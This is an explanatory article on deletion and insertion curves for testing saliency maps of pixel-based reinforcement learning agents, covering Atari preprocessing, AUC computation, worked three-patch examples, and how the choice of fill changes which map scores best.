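# Deletion and insertion curves for reinforcement learning agents, and the problem of out-of-distribution frames

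## Agents that act from pixels, and maps of which pixels matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many of the best-studied agents play video games and take only the screen image as input. A neural network turns the image into an action, but nobody can tell from the network's weights why the agent chose that action. A saliency map is a common attempt at an explanation. It scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the agent's output, and is usually shown as a heat map over the screen.

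Deletion and insertion curves test a map of which pixels matter to an agent. The tester removes pixels in the map's order of importance, or restores them to an emptied screen in the same order, and records how the agent's output changes. But a screen with many missing pixels may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the output may change because the screen is unfamiliar rather than because the agent lost information it was using.

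### From screen to action

Most of the relevant experiments use Atari 2600 games, and the usual way of preparing the screen images for a network comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The raw screen measures 210 by 160 pixels. Their program converts it to gray, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84. It then combines the last four such images into one input, the frame stack, because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. The agent therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers each time it has to act. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used gray, stacked 84-by-84 frames for its Atari experiments.

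*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the code for a typical network of this kind. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture and reduce it to a grid of 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so the network already combines information across time in that layer. A layer of 512 units then combines the filters' outputs, and the last layer produces one number per action, so a game with six possible joystick moves has six outputs.

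*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games built to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent sees a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. Cobbe and colleagues left out frame stacking because it made little difference to performance, so hiding an object from a Procgen agent means editing one image, rather than the four needed to hide the ball from an Atari agent.

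What the output numbers mean depends on the type of agent, and for that a few definitions are necessary. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode of play. In training, later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $t$ onward is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here written as the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Three estimates of future reward follow from it:

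$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a], \qquad V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now. The state value $V(s)$ is the return it can expect from the current situation, averaged over the actions it might take. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the agent's average action in that situation.

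The agent of Mnih and colleagues, the deep Q-network or DQN, is value-based. Its outputs are Q-values and it simply takes the action with the largest one, apart from occasional random moves that help it explore. It has no separate policy output. An actor-critic agent has two kinds of output. In the best-known early example, A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, one set of layers feeds both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the state value (the critic). The actor first produces a raw number $z_a$ for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

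$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the default algorithm in Cobbe and colleagues' work, also trains an actor and a critic. Neither A3C nor PPO gives a Q-value for each action. During training, both algorithms estimate the advantage from the collected rewards and the critic's output, but the network does not output an advantage.

These differences affect which pixels count as important. Suppose that in one Pong position the Q-values for up, stay and down are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2, and that hiding some object lowers all three by 1. The object matters to the state value, which falls by 1, but not to the choice of action, which is still up.

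### How researchers make saliency maps

The oldest approach uses gradients. It computes the derivative of the output for the chosen action with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) does this with the Q-value of a DQN-type agent. The method takes little computation, but *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out a limitation: the derivative of a classifier's "car" output shows what would make a picture more or less car-like, not what in the picture is evidence for a car.

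*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP distributes the output score backward through the network, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. A conservation rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. Negative pixel scores mark evidence against the output.

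Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one patch of the picture at a time with a gray square and measures how much the output changes. In a variant for games, Li and colleagues paint over a whole object with the background color and score the object by the change in the Q-value.

A gray square, however, adds its own edges and color to the frame, so Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blur a small region instead in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. In Pong, this smears the ball and gives the agent less precise information about the ball's position. For each frame, they make an actor map by scoring regions by the change in the logits, and a critic map by scoring them by the change in the state value.

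In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) objected that such maps also highlight features that have no bearing on the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, but the queen plays no part in the tactic behind the program's chosen bishop move. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), gives a feature a high score only if removing it makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others and leaves the other actions roughly as attractive relative to one another.

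RISE and LIME treat the network as a black box and run it on many altered copies of one image. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens parts of the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the network's average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on the altered copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's weights as the importance of each feature. On images, the features are usually superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighboring pixels.

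### Why a convincing map may still be wrong

Faithfulness (some papers say fidelity) is how well the map matches what the network actually uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, states that the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

Looking at the map cannot settle this. The same study cites sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some saliency methods can be insensitive to the network's parameters. Such a method may produce a map that looks excellent but explains little about what the network has learned. Atari games make it particularly easy for a map to look good. A Breakout screen shows a ball, a paddle, some bricks and a score on a plain background, so a method that only highlighted edges would still pick out sensible objects.

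An odd-looking map, on the other hand, may be right. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet while the ball was approaching, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle. Their explanation is that the ball and opponent move deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them. But these agents receive one 80-by-80 frame at a time and carry earlier frames in an internal memory (an LSTM layer), and the method blurs only the current frame. The agent may therefore have relied heavily on the ball and remembered where it was, and the map alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

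It would help to compare a map with one known to be correct, but making the correct map would require already understanding how the network reaches its output, which is what the map was meant to show. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation* (2021) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Human annotations are a poor substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognizes the car partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road, but a comparison with a box drawn around the car counts this as an error. Bach and colleagues found a similar effect in handwritten digits, where the blank area to the left of a 3 is evidence for the 3 because strokes there would turn it into an 8.

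Puri and colleagues collected more human judgments than most. Three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their marks better than the two older methods' maps did. In a separate study of forty club-level players, accuracy on puzzles was 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. These results are good reasons to show SARFA maps to chess players, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a map that marked the key pieces would help a player whatever the program had computed.

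Experimenters can sometimes arrange to know in advance part of what a faithful map should show. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most likely action, and trained agents to imitate the expert with the hints in view. A faithful map for these agents should probably highlight the hint pixels. Experimenters don't have this check for an ordinary agent in an ordinary game.

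Researchers still use saliency maps despite this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, includes 32 works that use them to explain an agent's actions. Fifteen build an attention mechanism into the agent, ten perturb the input and seven use gradients. Most of the experiments are on Atari games. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the typical study makes maps for a few frames from one trained agent, and a person then tells a story about the agent's strategy. They cite a review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that experiments had backed only 7% of such claims.

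Beylier and colleagues used LRP more carefully, adding up its scores over whole objects in Breakout for ten agents per algorithm. About 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks in DQN and a close relative, compared with about 20% in PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C). When they changed the color of the bricks, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward, while the actor-critic agents played much as before. Recoloring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This supports the claim that the DQN-type agents depended on the bricks. But the evidence concerns whole objects, averaged over many frames, so it does not show whether a map has ranked the pixels of one particular frame correctly.

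### The removal test

The removal test addresses that narrower question. It needs no ground truth for which pixels matter because it measures the network's own output as pixels are removed, starting with those that have the highest saliency scores. If the map is faithful, the output should collapse early, and clearly earlier than when the same number of pixels are removed in random order.

Bach and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 as pixel-flipping. They worked with handwritten digits whose pixels ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so they removed a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, and slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. They recognized that photographs would be harder, because a gray box hides a flower well but not a gray road.

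Samek and colleagues applied the method to photographs. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, until about 16% of the image had been replaced, and averaged the drop in the output over 5,040 images per dataset. LRP did best on all three datasets. On one dataset, replacing regions in the order given by the gradient map lowered the output less than replacing them in random order. Without this random control, the gradient map's falling curve would have looked like a success.

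The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed the two tests alongside RISE. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels first and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. Insertion starts with a blank or heavily blurred canvas and restores pixels, again most important first. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up each plot in one number, and a good map has a low AUC for deletion and a high one for insertion. A method's score deserves some caution when the test closely resembles the method. RISE finds important pixels by darkening parts of the image and watching the output, and the deletion test grades it by doing much the same thing. Samek and colleagues could argue that LRP had no such advantage, because it never perturbs the image.

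Both tests are still in regular use; *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that answers in text about images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out that the AUC depends on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them and which output the tester records.

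## How a deletion or insertion curve is computed for an agent

To compute a deletion curve, the tester starts with a trained agent, one recorded situation from play and a saliency map for that situation. The tester edits the recorded frames, feeds each edited copy to the network and writes down one output number per copy. The agent never acts on the edited frames, so the game does not have to run.

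### The procedure

Petsiuk and colleagues wrote the procedure for image classifiers. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, adapted it to agents in order to test VisionMask, a network they train to draw saliency maps for one particular agent. Deletion runs as follows:

1. Feed the intact input $s$ to the agent. Note the action it chooses, $a^*$, and the probability it gives that action. The tester tracks this same action along the whole curve, even if the agent comes to prefer another one.
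2. Sort the pixels by their saliency scores, highest first.
3. Choose a fill $r$, which supplies a replacement value for every pixel.
4. Replace the next batch of pixels with the fill, feed the masked frame to the agent and record the probability of $a^*$.
5. Repeat step 4 until no original pixels are left, then compute the area under the recorded values.

After $k$ batches, the agent's input is

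$$s_k = s \odot m_k + r \odot (1 - m_k)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the mask $m_k$ is 0 at the replaced pixels and 1 everywhere else. Insertion uses the same formula in the other direction. Its first mask is all zeros, so the agent sees only the fill, and each step sets the next batch of top-ranked pixels to 1.

If $h_k = \pi(a^* \mid s_k)$ is the recorded probability and there are $K$ equal batches, the trapezoid rule gives

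$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{h_{k-1} + h_k}{2}$$

The AUC is therefore the average height of the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) instead uses a plain average of the output over the steps, leaving out the starting point. The two results differ by $(h_0 - h_K)/2K$, which is less than 0.01 for a curve with 84 steps but matters for a very short one.

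### An example with three patches

Suppose a screen consists of three patches: a ball, a score display and a paddle. Each has the value 1, and the fill is 0. The agent can move right or left, with

$$Q(\text{right}) = 2\,\text{ball} + 3\,\text{score} + 1\,\text{paddle}, \qquad Q(\text{left}) = 3\,\text{score} + 1\,\text{paddle}$$

and its policy is the softmax of these two Q-values. The score display and the paddle add the same amount to both, so they cancel out in the softmax. The agent moves right with probability 0.88 if it sees the ball and 0.50 if it does not.

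Map A ranks the patches ball, score, paddle. Map B ranks them score, ball, paddle. These are the probabilities of "right" at each step:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

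Map A scores better on both tests, as it should, because only the ball affects the choice. The average over all six orders of the three patches is 0.69 for both deletion and insertion, so map B does no better than a random ranking. If the tester recorded $Q(\text{right})$ instead of the probability, map B would score better than map A on deletion.

Some researchers combine the two areas into one number. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, which gives about 0.25 for map A and 0 for map B. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which tests explanations of language models, runs deletion twice, once removing the most important features first and once the least important first, and takes the difference between the two areas. This also gives about 0.25 and 0. The two methods agree here because only one patch matters. When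 several patches carry overlapping information, deletion and insertion can lead to different conclusions about a map.

### Choices the tester has to make

Removing one pixel at a time from an 84-by-84 frame takes 7,056 queries per curve. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) restores 84 pixels per step, about 1.2% of the frame, so a curve has 84 steps. For 1,000 situations, this reduces the number of queries from about seven million to about 84,000. But the ball in an Atari game covers only a few pixels. If the ball, the paddle and a few bricks are all in the first batch, the curve cannot show which of them the saliency map ranked highest.

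Testers can also save queries by stopping early. Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* stops at 20% and divides the area by 0.20, so the result is still an average height. Even then, AUCs from curves of different lengths are not comparable, because a short curve leaves out the part where the curves for most maps look alike.

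The pseudocode of Petsiuk and colleagues blacks out pixels until every pixel is zero, then divides the horizontal axis by the number of steps taken. A photograph has few pure black pixels, so the loop runs through nearly the whole picture. But an Atari screen may be mostly black, and if a map ranks all the bright objects first, the loop ends early and the curve is stretched across the full axis. Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids this.

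Tied scores also need a rule. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so the map doesn't determine which of them should change first. Huber and colleagues restore the superpixels in order of importance but shuffle the pixels inside each one, so that an object gradually fades in. Another option is to change all tied pixels together. This follows from a version of the masks in which Yoshikawa and Iwata compare each pixel's score with a threshold. Batches then vary in size, so the horizontal axis has to show the fraction of pixels changed rather than the number of steps. Otherwise, a tiny superpixel would count as much as a huge one.

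Unlike a photograph, a stack of frames can be masked with one shared mask or a separate mask for each frame. Zuo and colleagues apply a single screen-sized mask to every frame, so there are 7,056 positions to rank for an 84-by-84 agent rather than four times as many. But because a moving ball is in a different place in each frame, masking its current position leaves it visible in the three older frames and also hides whatever was at that position earlier. The ball is removed completely only if the map marks its positions in all four frames.

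Separate masks for each frame would avoid this but make the ranking longer. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026), which explains video classifiers, goes further and computes separate curves for pixels and for whole frames. It replaces each removed frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which removes motion but leaves the objects in view. If a Pong agent's stack were filled with four copies of the latest frame, the ball would appear to stand still.

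### Averaging over states and comparing with chance

Each curve describes a single state, so testers compute an AUC for each of many states and report the mean. Huber and colleagues use 1,000 states per game. Zuo and colleagues use between 969 and 1,993 states per environment, the tenth of their recorded play that they kept out of VisionMask's training. Nearby states in a game look similar, so 1,000 states from a single stream of play are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated photographs.

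The mean also may not show that an agent had little preference to begin with. Zuo and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike a well-trained classifier, often has no clear favorite among its actions. One of their environments is a highway driving simulator with five actions, where an agent with no preference would give each action a probability of 20%. All six methods they tested in this environment had deletion AUCs between 19.8% and 20.9%. VisionMask came first with 19.8%, but LIME and RISE had 20.0%. When the curves are this close to indifference, a lead of 0.2 points is very weak evidence that one map is better than another.

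Both curves should be compared with a random control, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) made the comparison for deletion on 198 images with several networks. For one network, the heat maps had a deletion AUC of 0.544 and random rankings had 0.508, so the maps found important pixels less well than chance. For another, the maps did much better than chance, with 0.221 against 0.480. The random score varies with the network, the game and the fill, so testers have to measure it again for each agent. Zuo and colleagues compare VisionMask with five other methods but not with a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how good any of the six is in absolute terms.

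Even this control is imperfect, because deleting pixels in saliency order usually removes connected regions, while deleting them in random order scatters small holes over the whole screen. The agent may react differently to the two kinds of damage. Shuffling whole patches or superpixels would make the comparison fairer.

### What the AUC rewards besides faithfulness

The AUC depends only on the order of the pixels, not on how far apart their scores are. In Zuo and colleagues' comparison on Super Mario Bros., RISE had the best (lowest) deletion AUC, 18.9% against 20.4% for VisionMask. Yet its maps had almost no contrast, so a viewer would see nearly the whole screen highlighted and learn very little from it.

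The size of the marked area matters too, at least for masks that label nearly every pixel as either important or unimportant. Vasu and colleagues prove that insertion favors the larger of two such masks under certain conditions. Suppose a small mask covers a fraction $a_1$ of the pixels, a large mask covers $a_2$ and includes all of the small one, and both restore their shared pixels in the same order. Up to $a_1$ the two insertion curves are identical. The proof then assumes that the small mask's curve stays flat until the very last pixel returns, while the large mask's curve keeps rising with a slope of at least $\sigma$ until $a_2$. The gap between them contains a triangle, so

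$$\text{AUC}_{\text{large}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{small}} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2 - a_1)^2$$

With masks covering 10% and 50% of the pixels and a slope of 0.5, the larger mask gains at least 0.04. Deletion gives the larger mask no such advantage if removing the smaller mask's pixels already reduces the output to its minimum.

The assumptions of this proof are hard to reconcile, because they require the same pixels to be informative when restored in one order but not in the other. The large mask gains only because its extra pixels raise the output, yet the small mask's curve is supposed to stay flat even though it eventually restores nearly all of those pixels too. If the extra pixels are informative, the larger mask arguably should get a better score.

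Vasu and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They built artificial masks in which a fixed share of the marked positions came from a gradient map's ranking and the rest were random, then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the video. When 90% of the marked positions came from the ranking, the insertion AUC rose from 0.314 to 0.505, while the deletion AUC fell only from 0.242 to 0.218. When 10% did, insertion rose from 0.282 to 0.328 and deletion fell from 0.268 to 0.236. Insertion is clearly more sensitive to mask size, although larger masks also did somewhat better at deletion. One likely reason is that the tie-breaking rule sets most of the order when a mask is small, so the score depends largely on pixels outside the mask.

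Vasu and colleagues note that the effect does not take the same form in ordinary heat maps, where every pixel has its own score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) still describes a similar tendency there: insertion favors spread-out maps and deletion favors sharp ones. It recommends deletion because that test starts from the real picture, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black image that is far from it.

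Huber and colleagues instead dropped the deletion curve because it is too similar to the way perturbation-based methods such as RISE make their maps. The similarity is harmless if covering a region changes the output because the agent lost information. But suppose the agent mistakes a black square for a pit and jumps. An occlusion map will rank that region highly and score well on the deletion curve, even though the agent never used what the square covered.

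Switching to insertion only partly avoids the problem, because RISE and LIME also run the network on frames with large parts hidden. Huber and colleagues also used insertion scores to tune the methods' settings. VisionMask resembles the tests used to evaluate it even more closely, because it is trained to mark pixels so that the agent chooses the original action when it sees only those pixels and has no preference when it sees only the others.

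Other researchers optimize the curves directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a map-making network on smoothed versions of the deletion and insertion scores. Yoshikawa and Iwata instead fine-tune the classifier so that existing explanation methods score better on it. A map that does well on unseen states reflects something about how the network responds to masking, but it also reflects the test's artifacts. It needs checking with a different fill or, better, with a test that does not mask pixels. Fine-tuning the network raises a further problem for agents, because the improved explanations describe the changed agent rather than the one the tester wanted to understand.

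### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose the three patches are now a ball, an arrow pointing to where the ball will land, and some scenery. The agent moves right with probability 0.88 if the ball, the arrow or both are visible, and with probability 0.50 if neither is. Covering only the ball or only the arrow leaves this probability at 0.88, so a map made by covering one patch at a time gives both cues a score of zero, the same as the scenery. Zuo and colleagues criticize SARFA and the methods of Greydanus and colleagues for perturbing one local feature at a time, which misses the joint effect of several.

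Redundancy also raises the deletion AUC of correct maps. The ranking ball, arrow, scenery has a deletion AUC of 0.69, because the output does not fall until the second cue is removed. That was the chance level in the earlier example, but a random ranking averages 0.78 here, so the same score now indicates a good map. This makes AUCs from different states hard to compare, and a high deletion AUC may only mean that the agent has a backup cue.

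A map that ranks the ball first, the scenery second and the arrow last has an insertion AUC of 0.82, the same as the correct ranking, because the ball alone is enough to restore the output. Its deletion AUC is also 0.82, which is worse than chance, so only deletion shows that the map fails to mark the arrow. If the agent needed both cues to move right, removing the ball would be enough to collapse the output, and only insertion would show this failure.

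### Why criteria of faithfulness disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which three accepted criteria each prefer a different map. The model in the example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed.

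One criterion, infidelity, measures how well the values in a map predict changes in the score, and the map with values of exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1 does best on it. The other two criteria use only a map's top two features, and they resemble single points on the insertion and deletion curves. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those two features are kept. Keeping features 2 and 3 gives the best result, a score of 7, while keeping features 1 and 2 leaves only 1. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the top two features are removed. Removing features 3 and 4 gives the largest drop, 19, although removing either one alone barely changes the score because they are near-substitutes, like the ball and the arrow.

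Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by breaking each criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what model response counts in the map's favor, and how to combine the results. Insertion restores the top-ranked features in growing sets, counts a high output as favorable, and averages the results. Deletion-type tests remove the same sets and count a fall in the output as favorable. Insertion therefore tests whether the marked pixels are enough to produce the output, while deletion tests whether the output depends on them, and a heat map alone does not specify which of the two is meant.

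They conclude that the criteria measure different things. A faithful map must be accurate about the model, but what the map claims depends on what it is used for. For example, if a developer wants to know whether an agent's choices depend on the score display, deletion is the closer test. Someone looking for a small part of the screen that is enough to produce a given move should prefer insertion.

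This account fits the examples with two cues well, but it does not explain every disagreement. Two deletion tests of the same claim can still differ because one of them measures it badly. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to classify some choices, such as what replaces the removed features. Depending on the setting, a different replacement may change what the test measures or only add error to the measurement.

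## What is put in place of the removed pixels

An Atari agent's network needs all 28,224 of its input numbers at every step of a curve, so removing a pixel means overwriting it with another value, called the fill. Ideally, the fill would remove the information the pixel provided and add none of its own. No fill does this everywhere on a game screen, and the choice of fill can determine which saliency map scores best.

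### What each fill removes and adds

Black is a common default, and in code it often means setting the pixel to 0. It suits a game like Breakout, where the field is black. Painting the ball black leaves an ordinary frame without a ball, and painting an empty part of the field black changes nothing. This becomes a problem when the empty space matters. If an agent aims the ball at a gap in the wall, a faithful map should mark the gap, but the gap is already black, so painting it black doesn't remove it. The agent's output stays the same, and the map scores worse even though it marked the gap correctly.

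In other games, a black patch adds a new object to the frame. In Pong, for example, the field is brown, which becomes dark gray when the program converts the frame to grayscale, so a black patch has visible edges. A pixel value of 0 does not always mean black. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) standardized its images to have an average value of 0, so a pixel set to 0 has the dataset's mean color. Testers who report a "zero" fill therefore also need to report how they scaled the frames.

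Gray is a poor choice for a black background. The agent may respond to a gray patch in an empty part of a Breakout screen as if it were a brick or a ball. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a gray square might make a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant. Gray can also fail to remove what it covers. If the top-ranked pixels are exactly the pixels of the ball, painting them gray leaves a gray ball in the same place. Tomsett and colleagues noticed that overwriting every pixel along an edge with the mean color likewise only changes the edge's contrast.

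The dataset mean can be a single average color or a separate average for each screen position. A single color behaves like any other constant. The per-position averages form a picture of the typical frame, which in Breakout would include faint bricks. Replacing a brick with this average only dims it, and replacing an empty spot where a brick used to be partly restores the brick.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, so it adds no sharp edges. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) therefore used it for both deletion and insertion in *Poly-CAM*, though they warned that the altered images may still not resemble natural ones. How much blur removes depends on the size of the object. Suppose a ball covers 2 by 2 pixels on a black field. The blur used by Greydanus and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, would reduce the ball's peak brightness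 to about 7%. This leaves a faint smudge, but it is still centered where the ball was, with nothing else nearby. A blur with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, which Zuo and colleagues tried, would leave less than 0.5%. A wall of bricks would still appear as a broad band after either blur.

Blur also spreads information into nearby pixels. An empty pixel beside the ball has a blurred value slightly above zero, so replacing it with that value draws part of the blurred ball while the original ball is still on the screen.

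Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion but a constant color for deletion. On a constant canvas, the classifier might label an oval region restored early as a balloon, and blurring the canvas makes such outlines less sharp. They considered blur too weak for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They also report that every method had a higher insertion score on the blurred canvas, as one would expect if it still contained some of the picture. Because the deletion curve ends at a constant-color image and the insertion curve starts from a blurred one, subtracting one AUC from the other combines scores measured with different fills.

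Uniform noise gives each removed pixel a random value between black and white. It breaks up an object's outline better than gray does, but it fills the area with small edges, and in a game a bright speck may look much like a ball. If the tester draws new noise for each of the four frames in a stack, the specks flicker, and a network that detects motion from differences between frames may respond as if everything were moving. Using the same noise in all four frames avoids this but gives the area a fixed texture. Either way, the AUC varies with the noise, so the tester has to average over several draws. Huber and colleagues used both black and noise in their Atari benchmark.

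The game's background color is a natural choice, because many games, unlike photographs, have one. Zuo and colleagues had to define it separately for each game. In Super Mario Bros. and the racing game Enduro, they took the background color from each frame. In Ms. Pac-Man they used blue everywhere, and in the submarine game Seaquest they made one reference frame from the empty sea and the background of the oxygen bar.

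A background fill can remove an object cleanly, but the resulting frame may contain new information for the agent. In one Seaquest example, Zuo and colleagues removed half of the oxygen bar, and the agent switched from diving and firing to staying at the surface. The change shows that the agent uses the bar. But a half-erased bar looks like a half-empty tank, so the removal gave the agent a false oxygen reading instead of hiding the reading. Filling part of the ground in Super Mario Bros. with sky color may likewise create what looks like a pit.

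Fills that stay closer to the original scene, including plausible surroundings generated by inpainting models, tend to leave more information in place. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that, among existing fills for image classifiers, those that removed more information produced images that looked less like the training data.

### Why the best removal order depends on the fill

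The effect of the fill is easy to calculate when the agent's score for an action is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Overwriting pixel $i$ with the fill value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$d_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

If $d_i$ is negative, removing pixel $i$ raises the score. The pixels do not interact, so removing several of them lowers the score by the sum of their $d_i$. Removing the pixels with the largest $d_i$ first therefore keeps the score as low as possible at every step and gives the best deletion AUC. Insertion starts from $f(r)$, and each restored pixel adds its $d_i$ back, so the same order is best for insertion. Since $d_i$ depends on $r_i$, the best order for one fill may be bad for another.

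Suppose the score for "move right" depends on two patches. The ball's patch is bright, with value 1 and weight 1.5. The other is empty, with value 0 and weight −2. Its weight is negative because enemies sometimes appear there, which makes moving right a bad idea.

| Fill | Drop from removing the ball | Drop from removing the empty patch | Best to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.5 | 0 | Ball |
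| Gray (0.5) | 0.75 | 1 | Empty patch |
| White (1) | 0 | 2 | Empty patch |

Filling the empty patch with black leaves the score unchanged, because −2 × (0 − 0) = 0. Filling it with gray lowers the score by −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1, which is more than the drop from removing the ball. The agent and the frame are the same in both cases, but the gray fill affects the score as half an enemy in that patch would.

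Which ranking is correct depends on whether the map is supposed to explain the move only by what is present or also by what is absent. The agent moves right partly because no enemy is there, so a map that marks the empty patch is defensible, but a test that fills removed pixels with black cannot reward it. Filling them with gray, however, measures how the agent responds to an object that was never on the screen.

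In this model, replacing a pixel with a random value between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with gray, because the noise averages 0.5. If the two fills give different average results for a real agent, the cause must be the network's nonlinear response to features such as edges and specks.

Picard and colleagues prove that with a fill of zero, where $d_i = w_i x_i$, the optimal saliency methods for deletion are gradient times input, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from an empty image to the real one), RISE and occlusion. They then add uniform noise to each removed pixel instead of replacing it. The change in the score now depends on the pixel's weight but not its original value, and they find that plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, become optimal. However, noise between 0 and 1 raises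 a pixel by 0.5 on average and so changes the score by an average of $w_i/2$, so the score falls fastest if the ranking starts with the most negative weights.

An occlusion map that overwrites one pixel at a time with the fill $r$ gives each pixel a score of exactly $d_i$. If the deletion test uses the same fill, this map gets the best possible AUC on a linear score, whatever the fill is. A real network is not linear, so the advantage is probably smaller, but a comparison is still fairer if the test does not use a fill that some of the competing methods used to make their maps.

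### How much rankings change for image classifiers

In one of the earlier checks on a real network, Tomsett and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes. They compared four saliency methods with an edge detector that does not use the network. In each of 10,000 test images, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset mean or random colors, one pixel at a time, starting with the pixel ranked most important.

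Gradient times input did best with the mean fill, and SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide the output among the inputs, did best with random colors. A plain gradient map tied with deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, under the mean fill but beat it under random colors. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the methods ranked in the same order for both fills, but the edge detector was among the best. It ranks large areas of flat color as least important, and painting them with the mean color removes little that the classifier needs.

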